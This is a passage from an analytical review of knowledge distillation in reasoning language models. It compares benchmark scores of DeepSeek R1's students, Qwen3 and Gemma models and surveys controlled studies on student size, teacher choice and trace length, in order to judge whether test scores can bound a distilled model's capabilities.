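A single drop in ability would therefore produce much of the apparent collapse on hard tests. The scores are too coarse to rule out some additional loss. AIME has 30 problems, and the 1.5B student solved about two fewer than forecast. The benchmarks also mix easy and hard items, which shrinks the gap between total scores by an unknown amount. On LiveCodeBench, for example, R1 solved all of the easy problems, 83% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones. Some of the agreement across columns may be due to chance.

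### What a majority vote adds

DeepSeek also reported each student's majority vote over 64 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. Voting raised the 7B student's score from 55.5% on single tries to 83.3%, above R1's single-try score of 79.8%. Voting also raised R1's score to 86.7%, only one problem more than the 7B student. The 32B student also scored 83.3% with voting, although the two students were 17 points apart on single tries.

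Voting over 64 traces raised the 7B student's log-odds of a correct answer by 1.39, which is more than its deficit to R1 on this test. If the traces are equally long, generating 64 with a 7B model takes about twelve times as much computation as generating one with R1. That may be acceptable to a user who can download the student but has no access to the teacher.

A tester can't account for the gain from voting with a fixed correction. The 1.5B student rose from 28.9% to 52.7%, a smaller gain in log-odds, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The gain depends on how much a model's mistakes vary from try to try, and a tester can learn that only by running the vote.

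### What the students could do beforehand

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports test scores for DeepSeek's students and for ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. The instruction-tuned models' scores give only an approximate baseline for the students before distillation, because these models aren't the exact versions that DeepSeek started from. Each cell gives the instruction-tuned model's score and then the student's.

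| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.8 → 89.1 | 83.4 → 93.9 | 84.6 → 94.3 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.7 → 27.8 | 13.6 → 44.5 | 12.8 → 49.6 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8 → 49.0 | 45.5 → 59.1 | 49.5 → 62.1 | 71.5 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 63.5 → 59.7 | 67.5 → 68.0 | 82.7 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software tools) | 49.6 → 21.5 | 58.7 → 49.5 | 62.8 → 53.5 | 56.9 |

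On MATH-500, distillation closed between 76% and 81% of the gap between the students and R1. On AIME 2025 it closed between 37% and 64%, with the larger students gaining more. It closed about half the gap on GPQA, which needs both reasoning and scientific knowledge, and almost none on INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages. The 32B student scored 68.0% on INCLUDE, or 82% of R1's score, but nearly all of that ability was present before distillation.

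Tool use got worse. The 8B student scored 21.5% on a test of calling software functions correctly, a skill that AI agents depend on. That was less than half its stand-in's score. Qwen3-1.7B, a distilled model with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 56.6% on the same test, so 21.5% is not the limit for a model of the 8B student's size. DeepSeek apparently neglected the skill in training, and further training by someone else could restore it.

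### Newer students: Qwen3 and Gemma

Alibaba distilled six of its Qwen3 models from larger ones in the same family, using what it calls strong-to-weak distillation. The small models first trained on text generated by the teachers, then went through on-policy distillation with either the 32B model or the 235B flagship as the teacher. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for a later family that also handles images. The scores below are for Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

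| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B (flagship) | 98.0 | 81.5 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| 8B | 97.4 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| 4B | 97.0 | 65.6 | 55.9 | 61.8 |
| 1.7B | 93.4 | 36.8 | 40.1 | 51.8 |
| 0.6B | 77.6 | 15.1 | 27.9 | 35.9 |

MATH-500 has stopped separating the top three. The 4B student keeps 99% of the flagship's score there and 80% on AIME 2025.

These students fit the single-drop account less well than DeepSeek's. All four trail the flagship by 0.4 to 0.8 more in log-odds on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500. This could be a real extra loss on hard problems, or it could come from the ceiling on MATH-500 scores. If five MATH-500 problems were faulty, the flagship's true rate would be 99%, and correcting for them would remove much of the difference. The MATH-500 scores are too close to 100% to distinguish between these explanations.

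A distilled model's size is a poor guide to its scores. Qwen3-4B has an eighth of the parameters of DeepSeek's 32B distilled model and was released only a few months later, but it scores higher on AIME 2025 (65.6% to 49.6%). The DeepSeek model scores higher on two tests of knowledge, GPQA (62.1% to 55.9%) and INCLUDE (68.0% to 61.8%).

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also shows how much a student's score depends on whether its reasoning is switched on, which bears on whether that score can serve as a limit on its ability. Users can switch reasoning off, and doing so lowers Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 from 65.6% to 19.1%, though the weights are the same. That drop is 2.1 log-odds, more than the difference between the 4B and 1.7B models with reasoning on. A tester who ran the 4B model in the wrong mode would greatly underestimate its ability.

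The other comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which on-policy distillation improved a small student (the 8B model) that had learned from teacher text only. Before that second phase, the student solved 42.8% of AIME 2025 problems on a single try and 83.3% at least once in 64 tries. The second phase took 1,800 GPU hours and raised the single-try score to 65.5%, but the 64-try score rose by only one problem. So most of the improvement was on problems the student could already solve occasionally. Someone who had tested it before the second phase with one try per problem would have missed that ability.

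Google's Gemma 3 family is a starker example. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Google used distillation both in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and in the instruction tuning that followed. In Alibaba's tests, the 1-billion-parameter version solved 2.2% of GSM8K, the grade-school test, and 3.7% of MATH after pretraining alone. The instruction-tuned version solved 46.4% of MATH-500. MATH and MATH-500 are not identical and the prompts differed, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. A tester who relied on the pretrained model's low score on an easy test would have underestimated what the model could do after ordinary instruction tuning.

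Comparing Gemma models with each other does not give retention ratios, because every size is itself a student. The 12B model scores 85.6% on MATH-500 and 18.8% on AIME 2025, while the 27B model scores 90.0% and 24.0%.

### Reasoning and recall in 2026

Alibaba released its next small models, Qwen3.5, in early 2026. It is unclear how much distillation contributed to them, so their scores show what small models can do but are only indirect evidence about distilled models. The Hugging Face model page, *Qwen3.5 9B*, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 81.7% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 76.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one. R1 scored 71.5% a little over a year earlier. On the February 2025 edition of HMMT, a hard mathematics contest for high-school students, the two Qwen3.5 models scored 83.2% and 74.0%. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* gives an HMMT score of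 91.4% for a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, but doesn't name the edition. If the editions are comparable, the 9B model's score is about nine-tenths of the larger model's.

Factual recall has not kept up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found almost no change in it between generations. Its *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) compares the new 4B model with its Qwen3 predecessor:

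| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index of ability | 18 | 27 |
| Correct answers on a test of factual recall | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Wrong answers when it did not know | 84% | 80% |

The last row gives the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The 9B model did little better, with 14.7% correct. Wang lists knowing when to abstain among the abilities a student model can lose without any effect on its main score, and a test that rewards guessing would not detect that loss.

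The split probably arises because a small model has few parameters in which to store facts, but can extend its reasoning by writing more. On the same set of tests, the 9B model produced about 260 million tokens, while Alibaba's flagship, with 397 billion parameters, produced 86 million. A small model's reasoning scores are therefore sensitive to the token limit that a tester allows.

Humanity's Last Exam combines both demands. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* lists the 9B model at "133%" on this exam and "806%" on GPQA, an easier test of graduate-level science. The decimal points are evidently misplaced, which would make the scores 13.3% and 80.6%. Determining how much of that gap comes from the model's size would require the score of a larger model from the same family, tested under the same conditions.

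A distilled model with weak recall may lack the obscure facts that a dangerous task requires, and a high score in mathematics would not reveal this. But if a user supplies documents or connects the model to a search engine, its reasoning matters more than its memory.

### Whether the scores hold up on new material

DeepSeek trained R1 and its distilled models before the 2025 AIME, so their training data cannot have included that exam's problems. The distilled models scored much lower on it than on the 2024 exam.

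| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | −9.8 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 56.3 | −13.7 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 49.6 | −23.0 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 44.5 | −25.2 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 27.8 | −22.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 22.8 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 65.6 | −8.2 |

The 32B student's retention ratio falls from 91% to 71%. Its log-odds gap grows from 0.40 to 0.86, close to its 0.78 on MATH-500, so the 2024 exam may have understated the gap.

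Contamination is one possible cause. DeepSeek says in its Nature paper that it tried to keep test problems out of the training data, but that variants and discussions of them may have remained on the web pages it used. Memorised material could have helped the students more than the teacher if the students depended on it more. A harder exam would explain why all the models' scores fell, but not why the 32B student lost 23 points and R1 lost 10. Qwen3-4B lost only 8 from a similar starting score, but Alibaba finished it after the 2025 problems were public, which weakens the comparison.

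Chance could also explain a good part of the students' extra loss. For the 32B student, the extra loss compared with R1 is about four problems out of 30. All the students faced the same 30 problems, so a set that happened to suit them badly would have lowered several of their scores at once. Scores also vary for the same model, with DeepSeek reporting 75% for R1 on the 2025 exam and Alibaba reporting 70.0%.

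#### Renamed variables

Another check changes how a problem looks without changing the problem itself. In *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) compared classifiers that detect duplicated code or predict security flaws with much smaller students distilled from them. On unaltered code, the students' accuracy was mostly within three points of their teachers'. They then renamed variables and functions, which doesn't change what a program does, and searched for names that would make a previously correct answer wrong.

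In the worst case, the search fooled a teacher on 16.9% of the programs it had classified correctly and its student on 48.6%. The student's rate is 2.9 times the teacher's, so the paper's headline figure of a "285% greater" drop seems to be the ratio of the two rates, not the increase. In another setting, the attack succeeded less often against one of the students (43.6%) than against its teacher (55.8%).

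Awal and colleagues also introduced MetaCompress, a test that needs no altered code or answer key. It gives the teacher and student the same input and compares their chosen labels, their probabilities and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The 62% behavioural discrepancy mentioned earlier comes from this test.

In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella also found that compressed models were about four times less robust than the originals, and proposed adding the teacher's answers to rewritten code to the student's training. When Awal and colleagues tested students trained this way, the worst-case figure fell from 48.6% to 33.2%, but on flaw prediction with a different teacher, the added training made students slightly easier to fool.

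These are small classifiers, with teachers of around 125 million parameters, and reasoning models may not break in the same way. The results do show that a student can match its teacher's accuracy while relying on more superficial cues. This brittleness does little to support an upper bound on dangerous capabilities. If a student fails a security test because of an unlucky variable name, an attacker can rename the variable and try again.

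#### Effort and difficulty

R1 spends more tokens on harder problems. In competition mathematics, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether its six distilled students do the same. They gave R1, the students and the students' instruction-tuned counterparts a set of arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems with recorded human response times. They then correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took.

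The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for the students, and 0.53 for the counterparts, which had never seen R1's traces. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens as their counterparts relative to accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of the teacher's reasoning without learning when length is useful.

But the students averaged 90.0% accuracy on the problems, compared with 85.7% for their counterparts, and on syllogisms accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. The exception was everyday judgments about causes, where the average gain was small and three of the six students got worse. The 32B student scored 77.8% there, its counterpart 81.2% and R1 88.9%. So most of the students' reasoning improved despite the mismatch in effort, at least on problems that people usually get right.

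The statistical evidence is modest. It comes from one main teacher and six students from a single developer, and the difference between R1 and the students has a p-value of 0.044. If the finding is right, its main consequence for testers is that a student's long, careful-looking trace is weak evidence that the problem was hard for the student or that it can handle the material as well as its teacher.

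#### Longer inputs

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives partial evidence about long tasks through scores on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and track information in texts of increasing length. With 4,000 tokens of input, Qwen3-4B scored 92.7% and the flagship model scored 95.1%. With 128,000 tokens, they scored 67.2% and 86.0%, so the gap in log-odds grew from 0.42 to 1.10.

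The model of compounding steps predicts a deficit that grows with length, although RULER lengthens the input, not the chain of actions. An agent that breaks into a network has to read a lot of tool output and remember what it has tried, so this is one of the few ways in which short tests would overstate the danger.

### Pretraining and unknown teachers

Score tables do not show how much of a student's ability came from its teacher. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which must explain some of Qwen3-4B's lead over DeepSeek's much larger student. The rest comes from a different teacher and from on-policy distillation. DeepSeek used the same teacher and training data for its 7B student built on Qwen and its 8B student built on Llama, yet the 7B student scored higher on both mathematics tests, 92.8% to 89.1% and 55.5% to 50.4%.

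DeepSeek ran one comparison at a fixed model size. A 32B Qwen model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the 32B student distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. This is good evidence that R1's traces supplied something the smaller model did not readily discover by itself.

The model described as having no teacher may have had one indirectly. DeepSeek reports in its Nature paper that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. If so, R1 is a student to some unknown degree, as is any model pretrained on a recent copy of the web. Some developers also accuse competitors of deliberate distillation without permission, but a table of scores can't confirm or rule this out.

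To avoid this problem, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning traces common. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. The 7B model distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, but it was built on a newer generation of Qwen, so the 33-point gap reflects both the effect of the teacher and better pretraining.

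## Controlled experiments on student size and choice of teacher

Released models differ in several ways at once, so their scores cannot show whether a student fell short because of its size, its teacher or its training data. Controlled experiments change one of these and hold the others fixed. Most use small models and short training runs, but they can directly test whether a student's size limits how much it can learn and whether a better teacher makes a better student.

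### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple and Oxford, ran the largest of these experiments for *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from scratch by matching a teacher's probabilities for every next token, so the experiment concerns pretraining, not the later training on reasoning traces that DeepSeek used.

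The outcome they measured was cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%. Their law for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · (A / N_S^α′ + B / D_S^β′)^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
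| L_S | The student's loss, which the law predicts |
| L_T | The teacher's loss |
| N_S | The student's number of parameters |
| D_S | The number of tokens used for distillation |
| L₀ | The loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on D_S tokens |
| All other letters | Positive constants, fitted to the experiments |

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The last factor of the shortfall shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and training would match its teacher. The other two factors grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The square bracket changes the rate of this growth when L_T/L₀ passes d₁.

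A stronger teacher makes the student worse when the shortfall grows by more than the teacher's loss falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 while the shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.15. The student's loss then falls from 2.50 to 2.35. If the teacher's loss falls further to 2.1 but the shortfall grows to 0.30, the student's loss rises to 2.40. Busbridge and colleagues observed this effect, called the capacity gap, in their runs. In every case, the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's rose with the teacher's ability, until the student could no longer benefit from a better teacher.

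The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss. The effect of distillation depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve alone, and a larger student can make use of a better teacher.

The law fits the data to within about 1%, even when the researchers fitted it to weaker students and used it to predict stronger ones. But some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula cannot reproduce because the shortfall it predicts is always positive.

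With enough data and computing power, ordinary training always matched distillation for a model of the same size. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's training budget was below a threshold that rose with the student's size, and when the teacher already existed or had other uses. This result may not apply to training on reasoning traces, because the teacher generates that text and ordinary web pages contain little like it.

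The law's main limitation for estimating retention is that it predicts loss on web text, not success on any task. It can't convert a difference of 0.02 in loss into points on AIME. Loss is an average over all tokens, few of which involve competition mathematics, so two students with the same loss can differ widely in how well they reason. Later training can also change task scores greatly, as it did for the smallest Gemma 3 model, which could solve almost no grade-school math problems after pretraining. The law therefore doesn't provide the drop in ability that the Rasch model takes as an input.

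### Whether small students can learn from strong reasoners

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, reported a capacity gap in training on reasoning traces. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned students from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on worked solutions to MATH training problems and ran two comparisons.

One comparison varied the kind of trace. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced long traces that included reflection on earlier steps and revisions to them, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced short ones. The other comparison varied the teacher's size, using the 72B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. Each score below is an average over five mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 (a US school contest), AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

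| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
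| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short traces worked better for all five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and long traces worked better for all five larger students. The small teacher worked better only for students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, although the paper's headline claim covers students of up to 3 billion for both effects.

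Some of these differences are too small to interpret. AIME has 30 problems and counts for a fifth of the average, so one problem moves the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the difference between the two teachers for the 3B Qwen student or the 8B Llama student. The evidence that long traces lower scores is stronger. The 3B Qwen student scored 56.2% on MATH after training on long traces and 61.0% after training on short ones, and MATH has thousands of problems.

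Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the knowledge to follow a long argument. A 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general 1.5B model. They also found that training most changed the likelihood of words such as "wait" and "but". A small student may learn to sound reflective more readily than it learns to correct itself, which would fit the earlier finding that DeepSeek's students copied the length of R1's reasoning.

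However, even a student with fewer than 3 billion parameters can learn from long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from R1, a far stronger and wordier teacher, and scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. The best 3B student here solved three of the 30 problems (10%). DeepSeek used 800,000 samples instead of a few thousand, and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Both differences probably affect how large a student must be to learn from long traces.

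### Scores before and after distillation

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment on the six Qwen students with the original data and code, but also tested the students before distillation. Most had scored higher then. They could already reason fairly well, and fine-tuning on about 5,000 solutions seems to have overwritten some of what they knew. So the original comparison had mostly measured which traces harmed the students less.

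They also found a problem with Li and colleagues' proposed remedy of mixing long traces with short ones, or a large teacher's solutions with a small one's. The 3B Qwen student had averaged 45.9 when trained on one part long traces to four parts short, compared with 43.4 on short traces alone. But the runs on mixtures had updated the student's weights only a tenth as many times as the runs on unmixed data. When they checked a 7B student using the same batch size for both runs, the large teacher's solutions alone worked at least as well as the mixture.

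Another objection is that Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. This isolates the quality of the explanations, but it removes a practical advantage of strong teachers, which solve more problems and harder ones.

Kajitsuka and colleagues ran their own experiment on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning puzzles. To give distillation a chance to help, they chose tasks on which the teachers' average score beat the students' by more than 30 points. The students trained on each teacher's solutions to all the problems it had solved. One comparison used 14B and 72B teachers, and the other used a 32B teacher with short reasoning traces and QwQ with long ones. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

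Distillation consistently improved on the baseline in 11 tasks when teacher size varied and in 10 when trace length varied. A task counted as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes and its lead shrank or reversed as students grew. Eight of the 11 teacher-size tasks showed this pattern, but only 2 of the 10 trace-length tasks did. With teachers from Google's Gemma 2 family, 1 of 5 tasks showed it.

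Even 8 of 11 is weak evidence, because each task had only about 100 test problems and each configuration ran once. If two teachers taught equally well, the weaker model's students would still lead at the smallest size about half the time by luck, and a lucky lead tends to shrink at other sizes. Eight or more such cases out of 11 would then occur about one time in nine. Averaged over all 15 tasks and four student sizes, the 72B teacher's students scored 67.95% and the 14B teacher's students scored 67.49%, so the choice of teacher hardly mattered.

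The choice of teacher mattered more when one teacher was much better than the other. In bracket completion and word sorting, the stronger teacher solved 1.3 to 1.9 times as many training problems, and its students did as well or better at every size. Most of this advantage came from the extra examples. In the comparison of teacher sizes, when the researchers used only problems that both teachers had solved, the average difference between the students' scores on bracket completion fell from 18.5 points to 0.25.

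#### What 150 examples can do

Another result from the same experiment is more directly relevant to upper bounds. The table shows the 1.5B student's results on five of the tasks, in the version that used only problems both teachers had solved. This restriction left at most 150 training examples per task.

| Task | Student before | After 14B teacher | After 72B teacher | 14B teacher | 72B teacher |
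|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following swaps of seven objects | 16.4 | 94 | 93 | 85.6 | 98.0 |
| Finding when an event occurred in a schedule | 15.2 | 96 | 96 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 6.8 | 28 | 25 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 34.4 | 37 | 40 | 77.2 | 83.6 |
| Completing sequences of brackets | 0.0 | 12 | 12 | 31.6 | 61.2 |

On the first task, the student did barely better than guessing among seven options before fine-tuning. After very brief training, it solved 94% of the problems, more than its 14B teacher. A tester who saw only the first score could reasonably have concluded that the student couldn't keep track of the objects, but that score set no useful limit on what it could do after fine-tuning.

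The student improved at following swaps but barely improved at ordering objects from clues, perhaps because following swaps takes one simple procedure repeated many times, while using the clues requires a search through possible arrangements. The gains don't prove that the student became better at tracking things in general, since the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. But a narrow skill may be enough for someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose.

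### Adapting the teacher to the student

If a good explanation can be too hard for a small student, it might help to change the explanation without changing the teacher's ability. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *TeacherGRPO*, using reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for correct answers, for reasoning to which the student assigned high probability, and for cutting routine steps. They then distilled from the adapted teacher in the usual way.

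With a 3B Qwen teacher and a 0.5B student, the averages over four tests of reasoning and everyday knowledge were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original teacher | 67.9 |
| Adapted teacher | 69.4 |
| Student before distillation | 33.1 |
| Student of the original teacher | 39.2 |
| Student of the adapted teacher | 45.5 |

The adapted teacher scored only slightly higher on the tests than the original, but distillation closed 36% of the original gap, up from 18%. Simply training the teacher to imitate the student was less reliable. On a test of reasoning about dates, this training helped at first, but with more of it the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8% and its students got worse again.

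Part of the improvement may be in the form of the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 0.5B student rose from 35.8% to 44.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers were in a form the grader could not read. A 270-million-parameter Gemma student rose from 12.5% to 25.7% on a test with four options, where guessing would score about 25%. The gain on dates, from 20.1% before distillation to 40.2% with the adapted teacher, is more convincing.

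These models are very small, and changing the teacher requires access to its weights. But a student's failure to learn from one set of traces may be due as much to the traces as to the student.

### Finishing a half-written solution

Final scores also don't reveal where in a solution a small student gets lost. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a test called prefix recovery, which works as follows:

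1. Take a full solution whose final answer is known to be correct.
2. Show the student the problem and the first 25% of the solution, and let it write the rest four times.
3. Do the same with the first 50% and the first 75%.
4. Count how many of the 12 completed solutions reach the right answer.

They applied this to 1,000 solutions. Half were "robust", meaning the smallest student was likely to succeed on them, and half were "fragile", meaning it was unlikely to. Solutions in the two groups were matched in length. Three Qwen3 students then received the same solutions. The log-odds gaps can be calculated from the percentages in the paper.

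| Student | All solutions | Robust | Fragile | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% | 46.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% | 25.8 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% | 14.4 | 3.0 |

*Beyond Imitation* interprets the shrinking gap as a sign that larger students repair the fragile solutions first. But the gap shrinks only in percentage points. In log-odds it stays at about 3, as expected if extra size helped equally with both groups and the robust group was already too close to 100% to improve by many points. The choice of groups also favours a shrinking gap, because it relied on the smallest student's particular weaknesses. A different student of equal ability would tend to show a smaller gap between the two groups.

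For the 0.6B student, the gap between robust and fragile solutions narrowed as the prefix grew longer, from 65.7 points after a quarter of the text to 48.9 after half and 23.4 after three-quarters. The student could often finish a solution whose earlier steps it could not find.

This matters for upper bounds because a user can supply the missing steps from a textbook, a published method or a stronger model that answers harmless-looking parts of a question. A test that gives the student only the problem would then underestimate what the student and user could do together.

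The students had no extra training before this test, so prefix recovery measures what they could already do with help. *Beyond Imitation* separately tested what distillation adds. Each student learned from the next larger Qwen3 model on grade-school problems, with an objective that mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. On OlympiadBench, the 0.6B and 1.7B students gained 4.3 and 2.6 points, the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost 1.0. Gains on a programming test also shrank as student size increased, from 3.7 points to 0.6.

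The paper attributes this decline to the larger students' greater capacity, but the larger students were also trained differently. The researchers updated all the weights of the two smaller students, but for lack of hardware they trained only a small set of added weights on the two larger ones. A 4B model may also have had little left to learn from grade-school problems. And if the experiment used the released versions of these small Qwen3 models, Alibaba had already used distillation to train even the "undistilled" students.

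### Higher scores without closer imitation

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 14 reasoning tasks (six in mathematics and eight in common sense) and five instruction-following tasks. They compared three distillation methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the same training sets. This control is better than an untrained student because it separates the teacher's contribution from the effect of the extra training.

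Distillation helped larger students less. In mathematics, it improved the Qwen students' average by 10.4% at 0.5B, 7.5% at 1.5B, 5.4% at 3B and 0.2% at 7B. In common sense, the improvement fell from 7.8% to 1.9%. This looks like the opposite of a capacity gap, but the smallest students also had the most room to improve. The only larger Qwen teacher for the 7B student was a 14B model, which may not have been much better than the student on tests this easy.

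A teacher's own score barely predicted how much its students would improve. The rank correlation in mathematics was −0.01, and the 1.5B student learned more from the 7B teacher than from the 14B one. However, all the teachers came from two model families, so the study provides little evidence about a far stronger teacher. It mattered more whether the researchers first fine-tuned the teacher on the subject. Without this step, its students could score up to 40% lower.

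They then measured how closely the students resembled their teachers. *Agreement* is the share of problems on which both give the same final answer, and *fidelity* is how much the wording of their reasoning overlaps. Distillation raised fidelity, but neither measure correlated with better performance. On GSM8K, the correlation between fidelity and performance was 0.01, and on one set of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with their teachers did worse.

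Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer success at a task without transferring the teacher's way of reasoning. The evidence for this is limited, because two correct solutions can use the same method in different words. The students did depend on the teacher's signal. Adding a little random noise to the teacher's raw scores lowered the students' performance by a few points, and adding a lot lowered a 0.5B student's from 55.9% to 5.9%. For a tester, the safer conclusion is that a student may still be dangerous even if it doesn't resemble its dangerous teacher.

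### Full and shortened traces

In the experiment on small students, different models wrote the long and short traces, so the traces differed in more than length. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) instead took traces from one teacher and had other models shorten them. They did this with two recent teachers, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion, and collected about 283,000 correct traces from each. The shortened traces were between 9% and 21% of their original length.

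The table gives average accuracy on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. The shortened traces are those rewritten by a 70B Llama model. Training updated all of the student's weights.

| Student | Qwen3.5, full | Qwen3.5, shortened | gpt-oss, full | gpt-oss, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
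| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 77.6 |

Full traces gave the best results for every student with both teachers, including the 0.8B student, which is well below the threshold that Li and colleagues reported. The much larger training set is a likely reason for the difference. The older finding still has some support, because three of the four students did better with the gpt-oss traces, which were about half as long as those of Qwen3.5. A small student may learn better from a teacher that is naturally concise, even though cutting a given teacher's reasoning removes something useful.

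Which parts of a trace are cut makes a great difference. As a control, the researchers cut off each Qwen3.5 trace at the length of a shortened version. In mathematics, the 0.8B student scored 12.0% after training on these truncated traces, compared with 52.6% after training on rewritten traces of the same length and 64.1% after training on full ones. Students evidently need the later steps that lead to the answer.

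Mathematics also produced the one exception to the rule. The 8B Llama student scored 67.1% after training on full Qwen3.5 traces and 70.2% after training on shortened ones. Students trained on full traces write long responses, and this one reached the 8,192-token limit before answering on 6% of all questions. With a lighter training method, it reached the limit on 15%, and its mathematics score was 45.8% instead of 58.1%. A higher limit might well have reversed the order, so whether a student looks better or worse than a rival could depend on a setting the tester chose.

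Withholding raw traces would do little to prevent distillation if the developer still showed users summaries as informative as the rewritten traces in this experiment. The 9B student trained on the rewritten traces kept 96% of the accuracy it got from full traces. Accuracy fell most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points for the three larger students of Qwen3.5, possibly because the shorter traces leave out facts that the students would otherwise have learned.

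Hiding all the reasoning was more effective. A 9B student trained only on questions and final answers still scored 78.1% overall. In mathematics, however, it scored 31.9%, compared with 94.3% for a student trained on full traces by the same method. The answer-only student had learned to answer immediately, so its mathematics score may reflect that habit more than a lack of ability. A user might recover some of the difference by getting it to reason first. Griot and colleagues do not give the students' scores before training, so it is unclear how much distillation improved either kind of student.

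### Old teachers and familiar subjects

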